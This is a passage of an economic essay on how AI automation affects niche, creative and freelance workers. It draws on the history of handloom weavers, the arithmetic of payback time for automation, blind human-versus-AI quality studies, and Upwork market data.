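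For someone competing on cost, good pay gives other people a reason to automate her work, but pay low enough to deter them may be too little to live on.

### Small orders and changing fashions

Around 1840, handloom weavers still made some cheap cotton goods, such as blue and white checks for export. They kept this market because their wages were so low that, as Cunningham explains, machinery did not pay.

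Weavers of fancy cloth, such as patterned shawls and fine muslins, had better protection. Early power looms were unsuitable for fine weaving, and Murray reports that as late as 1833 it was not in mill owners' interest to make many of the finest goods. Small orders also favoured handlooms. The smallest efficient mill had a steam engine and 100 looms, and its owner lost money whenever they stood still. The cotton spinner John Kennedy complained in 1819 of having to keep power looms "constantly at work". An idle handloom cost nothing to a manufacturer who sent yarn out to cottages, so he could order a few dozen shawls in one season's pattern and drop the pattern when fashions changed. Cunningham writes that in 1840 people doubted whether anyone could ever invent a machine for goods that sold in small quantities or changed rapidly with fashion.

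Fancy work could pay well. At the end of the 1830s, government commissioners found that weavers whose work took both skill and strength, or unusual skill, earned 20 to 28 shillings a week, while the worst-paid earned 5 or 6. But only between a fifth and a quarter of Scotland's handloom weavers did fancy work in 1838, and Murray finds that their pay fell too. Depending on fashion was also risky. In the early 1840s, the weavers of Paisley, a town famous for its shawls, were in such distress that even the pawnbrokers complained about business.

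The protection lasted for about a generation. Scotland had 84,560 handlooms at work in 1838 and, by Murray's estimates, about 25,000 handloom weavers in 1850 and 10,000 in 1860. Most of those left in 1860 made fine and fancy cloth, and their number hardly changed until 1872. Then power looms became able to weave fancy patterns too. In the Irvine valley, one of the last centres, the number of weavers fell by more than half in five years. A fancy weaver aged thirty in 1840 could have stayed in the trade past sixty, but a fifteen-year-old apprentice would have seen it collapse when he was about fifty. By 1900 a few old men remained, making specialised cloth for elite fashion, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Workshop of a Handloom Weaver, Lanark ca. 1900*.

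### When automation repays its cost

Kennedy's problem was that a mill cost the same whether it wove a million yards or a hundred. Software has the same problem in a purer form, because most of the expense comes before the first job. The time it takes to recover that expense is

payback time = cost of building ÷ (saving per job × jobs per year)

Suppose a freelancer charges $25 to convert a supplier's odd invoices into a client's format, and software could do the same job for $5 once somebody had built it. Automation would save $20 a job, or $20,000 a year in a market of 1,000 jobs a year. A system that costs $200,000 would take ten years to pay for itself, and few buyers would wait that long for software that may be obsolete by then. A $5,000 system would pay for itself in three months.

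The next table assumes that buyers want to recover the cost of automation within two years. The last column shows how much more than the software's $5 the freelancer can charge before automating her work becomes worthwhile.

| Cost of building | Payback time at 1,000 jobs a year | Smallest market worth automating | Most she can charge above $5, at 1,000 jobs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 10 years | 5,000 jobs a year | $100 |
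| $5,000 | 3 months | 125 jobs a year | $2.50 |
| $150 | 3 days | 4 jobs a year | 8 cents |

At $200,000, she can keep the work at $25 and could even raise her price. At $5,000, she can keep it only by cutting her price to $7.50, which puts her in the position of the weavers of blue and white checks. The size of her market still protects her work, but she earns less than a third of her old pay.

She could move to a smaller market instead, but it would be worth less. When the software costs $200,000, a market just under the limit of 5,000 jobs is worth about $125,000 a year at her old price, enough to pay three people the $40,000 living wage used earlier. When the software costs $5,000, the limit falls to 125 jobs, and a market just under it is worth about $3,100 a year. She would need thirteen such markets to earn a living, and she would have to find clients and learn the work in each one.

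### How many small markets stay protected

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the cost of building software has fallen a long way towards the costs in the lower rows of the table. *Payrolls to Prompts* reports three cents of AI spending for each dollar of pay replaced. If the $200,000 cost of the system is mostly programmers' pay, and AI replaces that pay at the same rate, the system would cost about $6,000 and pay for itself in under four months. The smallest market worth automating would drop from 5,000 jobs a year to 150.

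The $150 row has some basis, because that was Claude Fable 5's budget for each project on the Remote Labor Index, although most of its attempts fell short of the professional's work. A tool that cost $150 and worked would pay for itself after eight of the freelancer's jobs. Neither the three cents nor the $150 is a market price for custom software, because both figures come from a much wider range of work.

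The bill for AI also leaves out the client's own time. Suppose the owner of the $5,000 system spends 40 hours specifying and testing it, at $50 an hour, and checking each result takes $15 worth of someone's time. The system then costs $7,000 and saves only $5 a job. With 1,000 jobs a year, it takes 17 months to pay for itself instead of three. In a small market of 125 jobs a year, it takes more than eleven years, so the client again has little reason to replace the freelancer.

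The cost of checking AI's work therefore now protects many small markets more than the price of software does. The leading models averaged 65% on Epoch AI's regular tasks, which is too low for anyone to sensibly skip the checking. AI use has grown more slowly among businesses with fewer than ten employees. This may be because the owner would often have to do the checking, though there could be other reasons. But this protection depends on AI making mistakes. If models become reliable enough for the client to check only one result in fifty, the cost of checking falls to 30 cents a job and the 17 months shrink to about four.

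Some small jobs are no longer protected by the fixed cost of automating them, because they need no custom software. A mill owner had to buy 100 looms before he could weave any cloth, but the Montreal translator's clients can paste a staff handbook into a general-purpose model that somebody else has paid to develop. She isn't protected even if only one company wants that handbook in French. She is safer where preparing the job for the model takes longer than doing it by hand, as when a museum wants forty faded handwritten labels translated once and would have to photograph them all and check every reading. She may well be the cheapest way to get those labels done, but she would need a great many such jobs to make a living.

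## Competing on quality: is human taste better?

The Montreal translator can try to compete on quality instead of price. If clients will pay extra for better work, she can charge more than a model costs to run and no longer has to rely on markets too small to automate. But one translation can be better than another in two different senses.

### Better and different

Every airline would rather have a maintenance manual with no errors than one with five. Economists call this vertical differentiation. All buyers rank the products in the same order, so the lower-ranked producer can compete only on price. But if two translations of a novel are free of errors and one is dry while the other is warm, publishers will disagree about which to print. This is horizontal differentiation, where buyers rank the products in different orders.

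When tastes differ, a producer whose work is valued less on average can still have customers. Suppose ten publishers would each pay $1,000 for a model's translation of a novel. Nine of them would pay only $700 for a human translator's version, but the tenth loves how she writes dialogue and would pay $3,000. The average publisher would pay $930 for her version, so a test that compares averages would favour the model. Yet even if the model's version were free, the tenth publisher would pay up to $2,000 to have hers instead.

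### The claim about taste

*Have good taste?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) collects statements from several technology executives who, early in 2026, named taste as the skill that AI would leave to people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, listed taste among the things that make a good research team, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "a new core skill". Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, predicted that once anyone can make anything, people's choices about what to make will set them apart.

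The argument for human taste has three steps. AI will make whatever somebody asks for, somebody has to decide what to ask for, and people know better than AI what other people will like. Without the last step, AI could also decide what to ask for. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, rejects that step because he thinks AI can learn anything it can train on, and he sees no reason why taste should be uniquely human.

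### A market for small computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the claim with real money. Their three studies involved 1,025 Americans and produced more than 1,600 games. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

In the first study, 296 people each designed three games. They started from a plain black-and-white game, such as falling blocks or a paddle and ball, and typed instructions to an AI coding agent, which rewrote the game. They tested the result, asked for changes, and stopped after three rounds. To get games with no human designer, Conlon and Schwardmann asked another AI model to make the same plain game "much more creative, engaging, and fun to play" and passed its one-paragraph answer to the same coding agent. The AI designer could not test or revise its game.

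Each participant then stated the most she would pay, up to $1, to play another designer's game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. A computer drew a random price, and she got the game at that price if it was below her maximum. Under this rule, she does best to state her true maximum, because overstating it could make her pay more than the game is worth to her and understating it could make her miss a bargain. The human designers received the stated maximum as a bonus.

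Buyers were willing to pay $0.47 on average for the AI's games and $0.37 for people's.

The second study recruited 180 people with creative jobs: 51 from the video game industry, 70 graphic designers and 59 content creators. In the third, 549 new buyers valued the professionals' games alongside games by amateurs and by the AI. They offered 0.16 standard deviations less for the professionals' games than for the AI's (a standard deviation measures how widely the offers spread), a smaller gap than the 0.31 for amateurs in the first study. If offers followed a bell curve, a random offer for a professional's game would be higher than a random offer for an AI game about 45% of the time.

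That is close to a tie, which is not enough for a professional. A client can get the AI's design for very little, so hers has to be better by enough to justify her fee.

Buyers also rated the AI's games more fun, polished and creative than either group's. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that the AI won partly by having more ideas. It sent the coding agent a single message per game, averaging 235 words, while professionals wrote 89 words per game over all three rounds and amateurs wrote 60.

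An average can hide a few brilliant designers, so Conlon and Schwardmann compared the two sets of offers at nine points from the lowest to the highest. The AI led at every point except the lowest in both studies, though some of the gaps in the third study could be due to chance. No group of star designers emerged, even though hundreds of different people would be expected to produce more outstanding games than one model answering the same prompt repeatedly.

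Before watching the AI work, amateur designers expected their own games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected theirs to sell for 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before they had played its game. Designers who had watched the AI later made games that buyers found more fun, creative and polished, but these games still did worse than the AI's, and the designers took less pride in them.

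To test whether buyers valued human design for its own sake, Conlon and Schwardmann told some of them who had designed each game. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents among buyers who did not know and 6.0 cents among those who did, a difference that could easily be chance. Without labels, buyers could not tell the games apart, putting the chance of a human designer at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for people's games. Knowing that their money would go to the designer also made no difference.

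This part of the result is weaker than it sounds. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about six cents either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a preference for human designers worth nearly seven cents, as much as the AI's whole lead. The label also described the human designer as somebody "who worked with an AI", so buyers were choosing between AI work directed by a person and AI work directed by another AI, not between handmade and machine-made work.

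### What the games leave out

The experiment limited both sides. The AI had one prompt and could not revise its work, and better models already existed. The Center for AI Safety found that Claude Fable 5 matched professionals on the Remote Labor Index about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code for these games.

The professionals could use little of their training. A graphic designer could not draw anything, and a game developer could not adjust the speed of a falling block by hand. They could only describe what they wanted, three times, for a bonus of at most $1 a game. Half of them finished the session, which included designing three games, within 50 minutes, whereas a studio would spend weeks watching players get stuck and fixing the cause. The study is therefore better evidence about professionals' first ideas than about their finished work.

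The experiment also tested only part of what people mean by taste. Graham's prediction is about choosing what to make, but the designers had to invent something, which is a different skill. Their judgement may have been good, since they recognised the AI's idea as better than their own when they read it. They did not have to pick the best of ten AI ideas. A person might add value that way, though an AI that predicts buyers' reactions might too.

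For a niche worker, the most important omission is customer choice. The experiment matched buyers and games at random, so nobody could look for a designer she liked, return to one, or commission a game. In the example of the ten publishers, this would be like sending the translator's version to one of them at random. If one buyer in fifty had adored a certain designer's odd sense of humour, the comparison would not have shown it, because it went no higher than the top tenth of offers. The $1 limit also made a devoted fan look much like a mildly pleased one.

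Conlon and Schwardmann expect their findings to apply to the creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets with stars, such as music and books. That seems right. The study is good evidence against the idea that people, even creative professionals, know better than AI what strangers will enjoy. A designer who has worked for the same four clients for ten years is in a different position, because she only has to please people she knows well.

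### Blind comparisons in writing, music and design

Writers have a stronger claim to a quality advantage than people who spend 15 minutes on a game. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers trained at leading American writing programmes. The writers and several AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between paired passages without knowing who had written them. No writer judged their own passages.

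The table gives the odds of choosing the AI's passage for its writing quality, relative to the odds of choosing the person's. A figure above 1 favours the AI. In the right-hand column, the AI had also been fine-tuned, which here means trained further on the complete works of the author in question.

| Readers | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 0.13 | 1.87 |
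| General readers | 1.82 | 5.42 |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) found that expert writers preferred human passages to AI passages 82.7% of the time. After the AI was fine-tuned on an author's books, they preferred its passages 62% of the time. In interviews, some of them said that preferring the AI's work had made them doubt their own sense of good writing.

General readers favoured the AI's prose even without fine-tuning. Earlier studies listed in *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) show a similar split, with ordinary readers often favouring AI while literary experts favour professional writers. An advantage that only experts notice is worth money when experts such as editors and prize juries choose the work, but much less when readers choose for themselves.

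General readers also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on writing quality before fine-tuning was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Careless answering may explain some of this disagreement. But if much of it reflects real differences in taste, general readers are a market for many kinds of writing, and no single style, human or AI, will suit them all.

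The test did not suit human writers perfectly. Novelists don't usually make a living by imitating other authors, such as Salman Rushdie, and a 450-word passage is too short to build a plot. But the AI models dated from 2024, so the test may also understate what current models can do.

Although listeners in one experiment leaned towards AI music when asked what they preferred, human-composed music did more to calm or energise them as intended. A spa that wants calm customers might therefore do better with a human composer. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) describes the experiment, in which 152 people listened to short instrumental pieces. The human pieces came from professional composers at Myndstream, a wellness music company, and the others from the AI music generator Suno, according to MIT Media Lab's *What listeners feel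 vs what they say*. Each listener heard only two human pieces and two AI pieces, so the result may depend on which pieces the researchers chose.

In pop and dance music, by contrast, listeners in 2024 were more inclined to replay AI songs than human ones, although learning that AI had made a song reduced its appeal. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports both findings. Despite this success in blind tests, AI songs still have a small audience. They account for under 3% of plays on the streaming service Deezer, which considers most of those plays fraudulent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Most AI songs have no fans, concerts or publicity behind them, so the low share doesn't prove that they are worse. It suggests that musicians compete on much more than how a song sounds to someone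 who doesn't know the artist.

Advertising is a harder test because people who click on an advert are not trying to judge it. NYU Stern reports research in which adverts made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than adverts by human experts. Using AI to modify the experts' adverts brought no significant improvement. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Columbia and Harvard studied more than 16 billion showings of real adverts and, according to MediaPost, paired AI and human adverts from the same advertiser, campaign and day. People clicked on 0.76% of the AI adverts and 0.65% of the human ones, but the two did about equally well under the strictest statistical controls.

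Human designers keep a clearer lead at the top of their profession. For *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning posters, packaging, books and other designs, and gave them to six image models. All six scored below the award winners on originality, and only one, ArtArk, scored above them overall. The overall scores are hard to trust because the judge was itself an AI model and the benchmark's code is in an online repository under ArtArk's name. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. If the judge in *DesignTaste* also overrates AI work, the models' low scores for originality are more believable than ArtArk's high overall score. But award winners are the best of a very large field, so their lead doesn't show that most designers have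 one.

The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's tests of office work show that people also still win most comparisons of whole projects. Two of the index's projects suggest why AI does better in quick tests. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, and Claude Fable 5's version looked good until evaluators examined the prongs that hold the stone. Another wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom along with the 3D model behind them. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. Someone who looked at the pictures for a minute could easily have preferred the AI's work, but a builder who tried to use the model would not. A professional's quality advantage is therefore safest where the client will use the work in ways that expose its faults.

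### Whether AI's sameness leaves room

Buyers might prefer AI work in each comparison and still want human work if the AI work is all alike. A buyer may love the first AI game she sees but be bored by the fiftieth. The buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment valued no more than four games each, so they had little chance to get bored.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the best-known case that AI models repeat themselves on open-ended requests and give answers similar to other models'. In its main example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and nearly all the answers seemed to fall into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, but there were also pickpockets, glaciers,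 candles and many rarer images. Answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried. They also note that the original study collected no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows how many people would have chosen a river too.

Even so, 80.5% is a high share for rivers. If five watchmakers each asked a model for a metaphor to use in an advert, there is about a 99% chance that at least two would get a river, and a one in three chance that all five would. A watchmaker who wants to stand out therefore has a reason to pay for something else, but a company that wants its staff handbook in French doesn't, because it doesn't care whether other companies' handbooks sound the same.

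AI's prose is also recognisable. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports a test where two leading models correctly identified which company's model had written 98% of texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. A recognisable style can cost firms money once buyers learn to notice it. In the field study of adverts, AI adverts that did not look like AI drew more clicks than human ones, while those that looked artificial did worse.

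The sameness of AI writing is an unreliable advantage for human workers because it is partly a default that users can change. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found them repetitive on common subjects, but almost as varied as human poems when the request was rare or unusual. The watchmaker may be able to get a less predictable answer just by adding "no rivers" to the prompt.

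Some sameness may be harder to remove. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of this research, cites evidence that each extra AI essay adds less variety to a collection than each extra human one, and that the gap grows as the collection does. This would matter most to a magazine or a record label, which has to offer its audience something new every month. People who know what has already been done can probably find paid work steering AI away from it. But one person can steer a lot of AI output, so this work may not employ many people.

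### How long a lead in quality lasts

Learning to produce better work than AI is worthwhile only if the advantage lasts longer than the training. A degree in creative writing typically takes two or three years. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Expert graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than a human expert's 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). In later results, the best model reached roughly 74%. The Center for AI Safety reported that the top score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year. Progress could slow, and the projects AI still fails may be the hardest, but a student choosing a course today cannot count on a slowdown.

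The blog post *Taste Is Not a Moat* draws the same conclusion about judgement. It argues that taste is valuable only to the extent that it beats AI's default output, which improves every few months. On this view, people can still profit from good taste if they keep finding new things that AI does badly and act on them quickly. Some people will be very good at this, but it is more like trading on news than practising a profession, because each advantage lasts only until AI catches up.

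An advantage from being different should last longer than one from being better. However good models become, the tenth publisher may still prefer the translator's dialogue. She could lose that advantage if a model learns to write like her. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on one author's books and generating a novel's length of text cost a median of $81. The amount the author had written made little difference to how well the fine-tuning worked. Fine-tuning also removed most of the signs of AI authorship. Detection software recognised 97% of the AI passages before fine-tuning and only 3% afterwards.

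The authors in that experiment had all published books that a model could study. A model could learn to imitate a translator from her published novels in the same way, if the law allows the training, which many authors are now contesting in court. Her unpublished knowledge is harder to copy. For example, she may know from twenty years of arguments with a novelist which jokes the novelist would rather cut than explain, and a model can learn this only if one of them discloses it.

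## Specialising in a skill: what freelance markets show

The translator's knowledge of one novelist's mind is hard to copy, but it serves only one client. The usual advice to people in this position is to learn a skill that many clients need and few people have, such as translating patents or automating a company's marketing. Online freelance markets offer some of the best early evidence on whether this works.

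An employer who adopts AI may take years to shrink a department, but a freelance client can decide not to post the next job. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, writing for Brookings, describe Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, as a spot market for short, usually remote projects. They add that employment statistics may miss AI's early effects, because AI can take over some of a worker's tasks without replacing the worker. Upwork's clients see each freelancer's hourly rate, ratings and work history before they hire, and can switch to someone else after one contract.

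These features make Upwork a harsh test. The Montreal translator's regular clients know her, and some would hesitate to drop her, while a freelancer on a platform competes with thousands of others for jobs from strangers. Other professionals will therefore probably see the same effects later and in a milder form.

### After ChatGPT and the image generators

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied Upwork freelancers before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Among freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected heavily, such as writing, monthly jobs fell by 2% and monthly earnings by 5.2% relative to those in less affected occupations, which works out to about 3% less per job. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and reports steeper falls among freelancers who made images, after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out.

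Rajpal (2026) notes in *From Producing to Validating* that experienced, top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest and may have lost more. One explanation is that AI narrows the gap between good and ordinary work. If AI raises the value of an ordinary writer's article from $300 to $480 and an excellent writer's from $500 to $520, a client who used to pay up to $200 extra for the excellent writer will now pay at most $40 extra.

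Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, cites a study of job posts by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work that AI could easily do fell by 21% relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

Ole Teutloff and co-authors distinguished skills that AI can substitute for from skills that it complements. Demand for substitutable skills fell, as described earlier for writing and translation, while demand for AI-specific work grew. However, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, including Teutloff, report in a review that demand for novices fell even in the jobs that AI complements. Moving into a growing field was therefore harder for people who had to start there as beginners.

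Freelancers' responses only partly matched the advice to specialise. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) cites a finding by Yiu and co-authors that freelancers applied for a wider variety of jobs in search of new niches. Knowledge at Wharton reports that established freelancers who faced more competition shifted their bids from jobs worth over $1,000 towards cheaper ones, and that highly skilled freelancers were much more likely to do this. Cheaper jobs may have been easier to win, but according to Upwork, AI would hit the cheapest ones next.

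### Clients pay less attention to skill

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They turned the text of each profile into numbers that capture its meaning and trained a model to predict how many contracts each person would win. They then measured how much the predictions relied on signs of skill (job titles, education, past work and ratings) and how much on the posted hourly rate.

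The shift from skill to price mentioned earlier came mainly from signs of skill losing importance. After ChatGPT's release, they became 7.8% less important in the job categories most exposed to AI, relative to a category with no exposure, while price became only 1.1% more important. Both effects grew over time and were largest at the end of the period. Freelancers with strong profiles also lost part of their lead in winning contracts, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. This pattern is consistent with clients increasingly seeing freelancers as interchangeable.

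A loss of 7.8% is far from a collapse, and a good record still helps. But the sample contains only people who had work in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026. It excludes anyone who gave up and closed their account, so the study may understate the loss. It also excludes newcomers.

### Upwork in 2026

In the spring, Upwork (2026) told investors that faster adoption of AI since late February had reduced client activity on contracts of $500 or less. It blamed worries about war for a separate slowdown in larger contracts. Barchart quotes the chief executive, Hayden Brown, as calling AI's overall effect "marginally a net headwind" for the company.

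Clients spent $914 million on Upwork in the third quarter of 2026 (Upwork, 2026), down from $1.02 billion a year earlier (Quartr, *Upwork (UPWK) Q3 2025 earnings summary*, 2025). Spending per contract rose by 9% to a record. Together these figures imply that the number of contracts fell by roughly 18%.

Upwork presents the rise in average spending per client as a shift towards more valuable work, but part of it may come from small clients leaving. Suppose a market has ten clients who spend $500 each and ten who spend $10,000 each. If five of the small clients leave, average spending rises from $5,250 to about $6,800, even though no client spends more and total spending falls. Such departures can't explain the whole increase, because contracts worth $100,000 or more rose by 7%.

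Counts of job posts are less encouraging for specialists. In *The Upwork market in Q2 2026*, Ovcharenko (2026) counted 448,118 posts between April and June, 14.2% fewer than in the previous three months. Ovcharenko's company, GigRadar, sells software for bidding on Upwork jobs. Posts for experts fell by 19.1% and posts for beginners by 10.9%. Fixed-price jobs over $5,000 fell by 18.8% and those under $100 by 12.2%. Median pay for jobs under $500 stayed at about $75.

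Posts for large jobs can fall while large contracts grow if clients give the work to freelancers they already know. Upwork partly credits existing clients for the growth in spending per client. If this is the explanation, the growth in large contracts mostly helps freelancers who already have good clients and does little for newly trained specialists looking for their first.

Widely repeated figures show beginners losing the most. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, says the share of Upwork posts for beginners fell from nearly 15% in 2024 to under 9% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, the number of beginner posts fell by another 29.3%, to 75,268, while all posts fell by 19.1%. These counts come from Vollna, an outside data firm, not from Upwork. They cover a longer period than Ovcharenko's single quarter, so both sets of figures may be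 right. Beginners' jobs may have declined first, and experts' jobs may now be following.

A weak economy in rich countries is another possible cause. Ovcharenko found that posts from French clients fell by 31% in one quarter while posts from Pakistani clients rose by 6%, which he thinks fits this explanation better than AI. But his breakdown by type of work points towards AI. Work that a freelancer delivers as a digital file fell by 19.9%, and presentation design by 38.9%, while work that needs a live person, such as telephone sales, fell by only 1.6%. A recession would not obviously cut presentation design so much more than telephone sales.

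This breakdown suggests that the difficulty of a specialism matters less than whether the client needs anything besides a file. In translation, the finished work is nearly always a file. The median fixed-price translation job on Upwork paid $36, compared with $188 for legal work. At $36 a job, a translator would need over 1,100 jobs a year to earn the $40,000 living wage, before Upwork's fee.

### AI skills as a specialism

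Freelancers often hear that they should specialise in AI. Upwork reported that spending on freelancers with AI skills rose 55% year on year to $112 million in the third quarter. That is about 12% of all spending on the platform. Spending on everyone else must have fallen about 15%. Some of this shift may be relabelling, since a web developer who adds AI to her profile could move from one group to the other without changing her work.

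Huxiu reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the first quarter of 2026, while average pay per contract fell by 13%. The figures probably come from Upwork's Future Workforce Index (2026), which uses the company's own data about AI-related contracts. Total spending on this work must therefore have risen by about 65%, but more freelancers were also competing for it. Huxiu cites research by the platform Freelancer in which generative AI projects attracted 1.88 times as many bids as ordinary ones. Earnings from basic AI tasks fell by 28%.

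Hasan's interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025 help explain why using AI well may not raise pay for long. Twenty-one used generative AI, and sixteen said it was replacing freelance work. Eleven of those sixteen thought it would mainly replace somebody else, such as beginners or people in other trades. In what Hasan calls an adoption bind, each freelancer uses AI to keep up, but the price of the work falls once competitors and clients use it too. One man said freelancers he knew had once refused to design a logo for less than $5, and that people now charged $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first and AI second. Only three of the thirty directly described pressure on prices, so the interviews show how the bind could work but not how common it is.

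### Illustrators and translators

Many illustrators already sell something distinctive, their own style. Even so, almost half of British illustrators have lost work to generative AI, according to a survey by their trade association reported in Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026). The true share may be lower, because illustrators harmed by AI had more reason to reply. The invitation to what appears to be the same survey, the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, lists reduced fees and imitation of style among AI's effects and says that the answers will help to inform decision-makers.

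The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025), a separate survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide, found that their income growth was declining. The full effect on pay may also take time to appear. Makridis (2026) suggests that creative work may first demand more time and coordination, and that pay may change later.

The survey of Quebec translators described earlier shows that many have turned to specialisation, but not whether those who did so are better off.

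### Which part of the job AI takes

The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson made the distinction mentioned earlier between automating a job's simple tasks, which tends to raise pay for the expertise that remains, and automating its expert tasks, which tends to lower pay.

Suppose a legal translator spends 30 hours a week on plain text, which any bilingual person could translate for $20 an hour, and 10 hours on legal terms, work that takes training and is worth $80 an hour. While one person has to do both, clients pay her $1,400 a week, or $35 an hour. The table shows what happens if AI takes over either part. The last column assumes that 100 translators did the work before and that clients order no more than they used to.

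| | Human work left per week's translation | Cost of that work | Pay per hour | Full-time translators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 hours | $1,400 | $35 | 100 |
| AI translates the plain text | 10 hours | $800 | $80 | 25 |
| AI handles the legal terms | 30 hours | $600 | $20 | 75 |

Lower prices might lead clients to order more. If they ordered twice as much, there would be work for 50 people at $80 an hour in the first case, and for 150 people at $20 in the second. Autor and Thompson found this pattern in four decades of American data. Where automation removed the simple tasks, wages rose and employment fell. Where it removed the expert tasks, wages fell and employment rose. Specialists who hope to gain from AI are therefore usually hoping to be among the fewer people who still have work in their field.

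Marketing automation may be an example of the first case. Huxiu describes Marcus Grimm, a freelancer with over 20 years' experience whose story Upwork has publicised. AI helped cut the time he spent on each client from ten hours a week to about five, so he went from four clients to eight, and he charged some new ones 20% more per hour. If he bills by the hour, a new client pays 40% less than an old one did, even at the higher rate, and his income has risen by at most 20%, because he still works about 40 hours a week for clients. But if AI lets every such consultant serve twice as many clients, they will need twice as many in total to stay busy.

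Post-editing machine translation pays less than translating from scratch, because clients regard it as work that almost anyone can do. This is so even though the machine handles the easy sentences and, as Rajpal points out, correcting fluent but inaccurate text can take more care than translating from scratch. Pay depends on how much expertise the client thinks a task needs, which may be less than it really needs. Clients can also lower the price by saying that AI could do the work, without using it or even being right. One of the women Hasan interviewed said that clients offered her less for a design because "I can do this with AI, too."

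Rajpal also argues that correction work erodes the skill it depends on. A writer who mostly repairs AI drafts gets little practice at writing. As models improve, their drafts will need less repair, and she may then have neither her old skill nor a new one to sell. Rajpal calls this compounding deskilling. The idea is a prediction in a position paper, supported by interviews that are still under way, and nobody has yet measured the effect over a career.

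So far, demand for this kind of work is growing. Upwork research cited by Huxiu found that jobs fixing or finishing AI's output rose by 70% in a year. Software had more than eight times as many of these jobs as in 2023. Some require expertise. A developer in Hasan's study said that clients often build 60 to 70% of a program with AI, get stuck, and then need somebody fairly senior to finish it. Specialists can do well from such jobs while they last, but each improvement in AI lets clients do more of the work themselves.

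### Do specialists earn more because they specialised?

Specialists may earn more than generalists simply because better workers tend to specialise. Suppose ninety translators earn $40,000 a year and ten unusually good ones earn $80,000. If those ten move into patents and keep earning $80,000, patent translators will earn twice as much as the others, although specialising raised nobody's pay. An average translator who follows them may still earn $40,000.

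The freelance data give reason to suspect this kind of sorting. In research reported by Knowledge at Wharton, skilled freelancers were much more likely to change the kind of job they bid for, so those who moved differed from those who stayed. Grimm had two decades of experience before he used AI to take on more clients. None of these studies follows the same people before and after they specialised and compares them with similar people who did not, so they cannot show how much an average freelancer would gain by specialising.

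But talent isn't the whole explanation either, because the top-rated freelancers in Hui, Reshef and Zhou's study did no better than others in their occupations. In the years after ChatGPT's release, working in an occupation that AI hardly affected was apparently better than being among the best in one that it affected heavily. This is a reason to change fields, at least for somebody who is able to start again as a beginner.

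### How beginners become specialists

Freelancers have traditionally learned on small paid jobs. Clients bought a beginner's $50 banner because it was good enough to use, and she improved by making it. If AI makes an acceptable banner for $1, nobody will pay her more than that for hers. If she has to make 200 banners before she is good enough for harder work, she would once have earned $10,000 while learning and would now earn $200. She can still learn this way, but she needs savings, family support or another job.

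The more promising fields also have few openings for beginners. Upwork's IT and networking category includes much of its AI work. Huxiu reports that only about 4% of posts in that category are for beginners, while nearly 47% are for experts.

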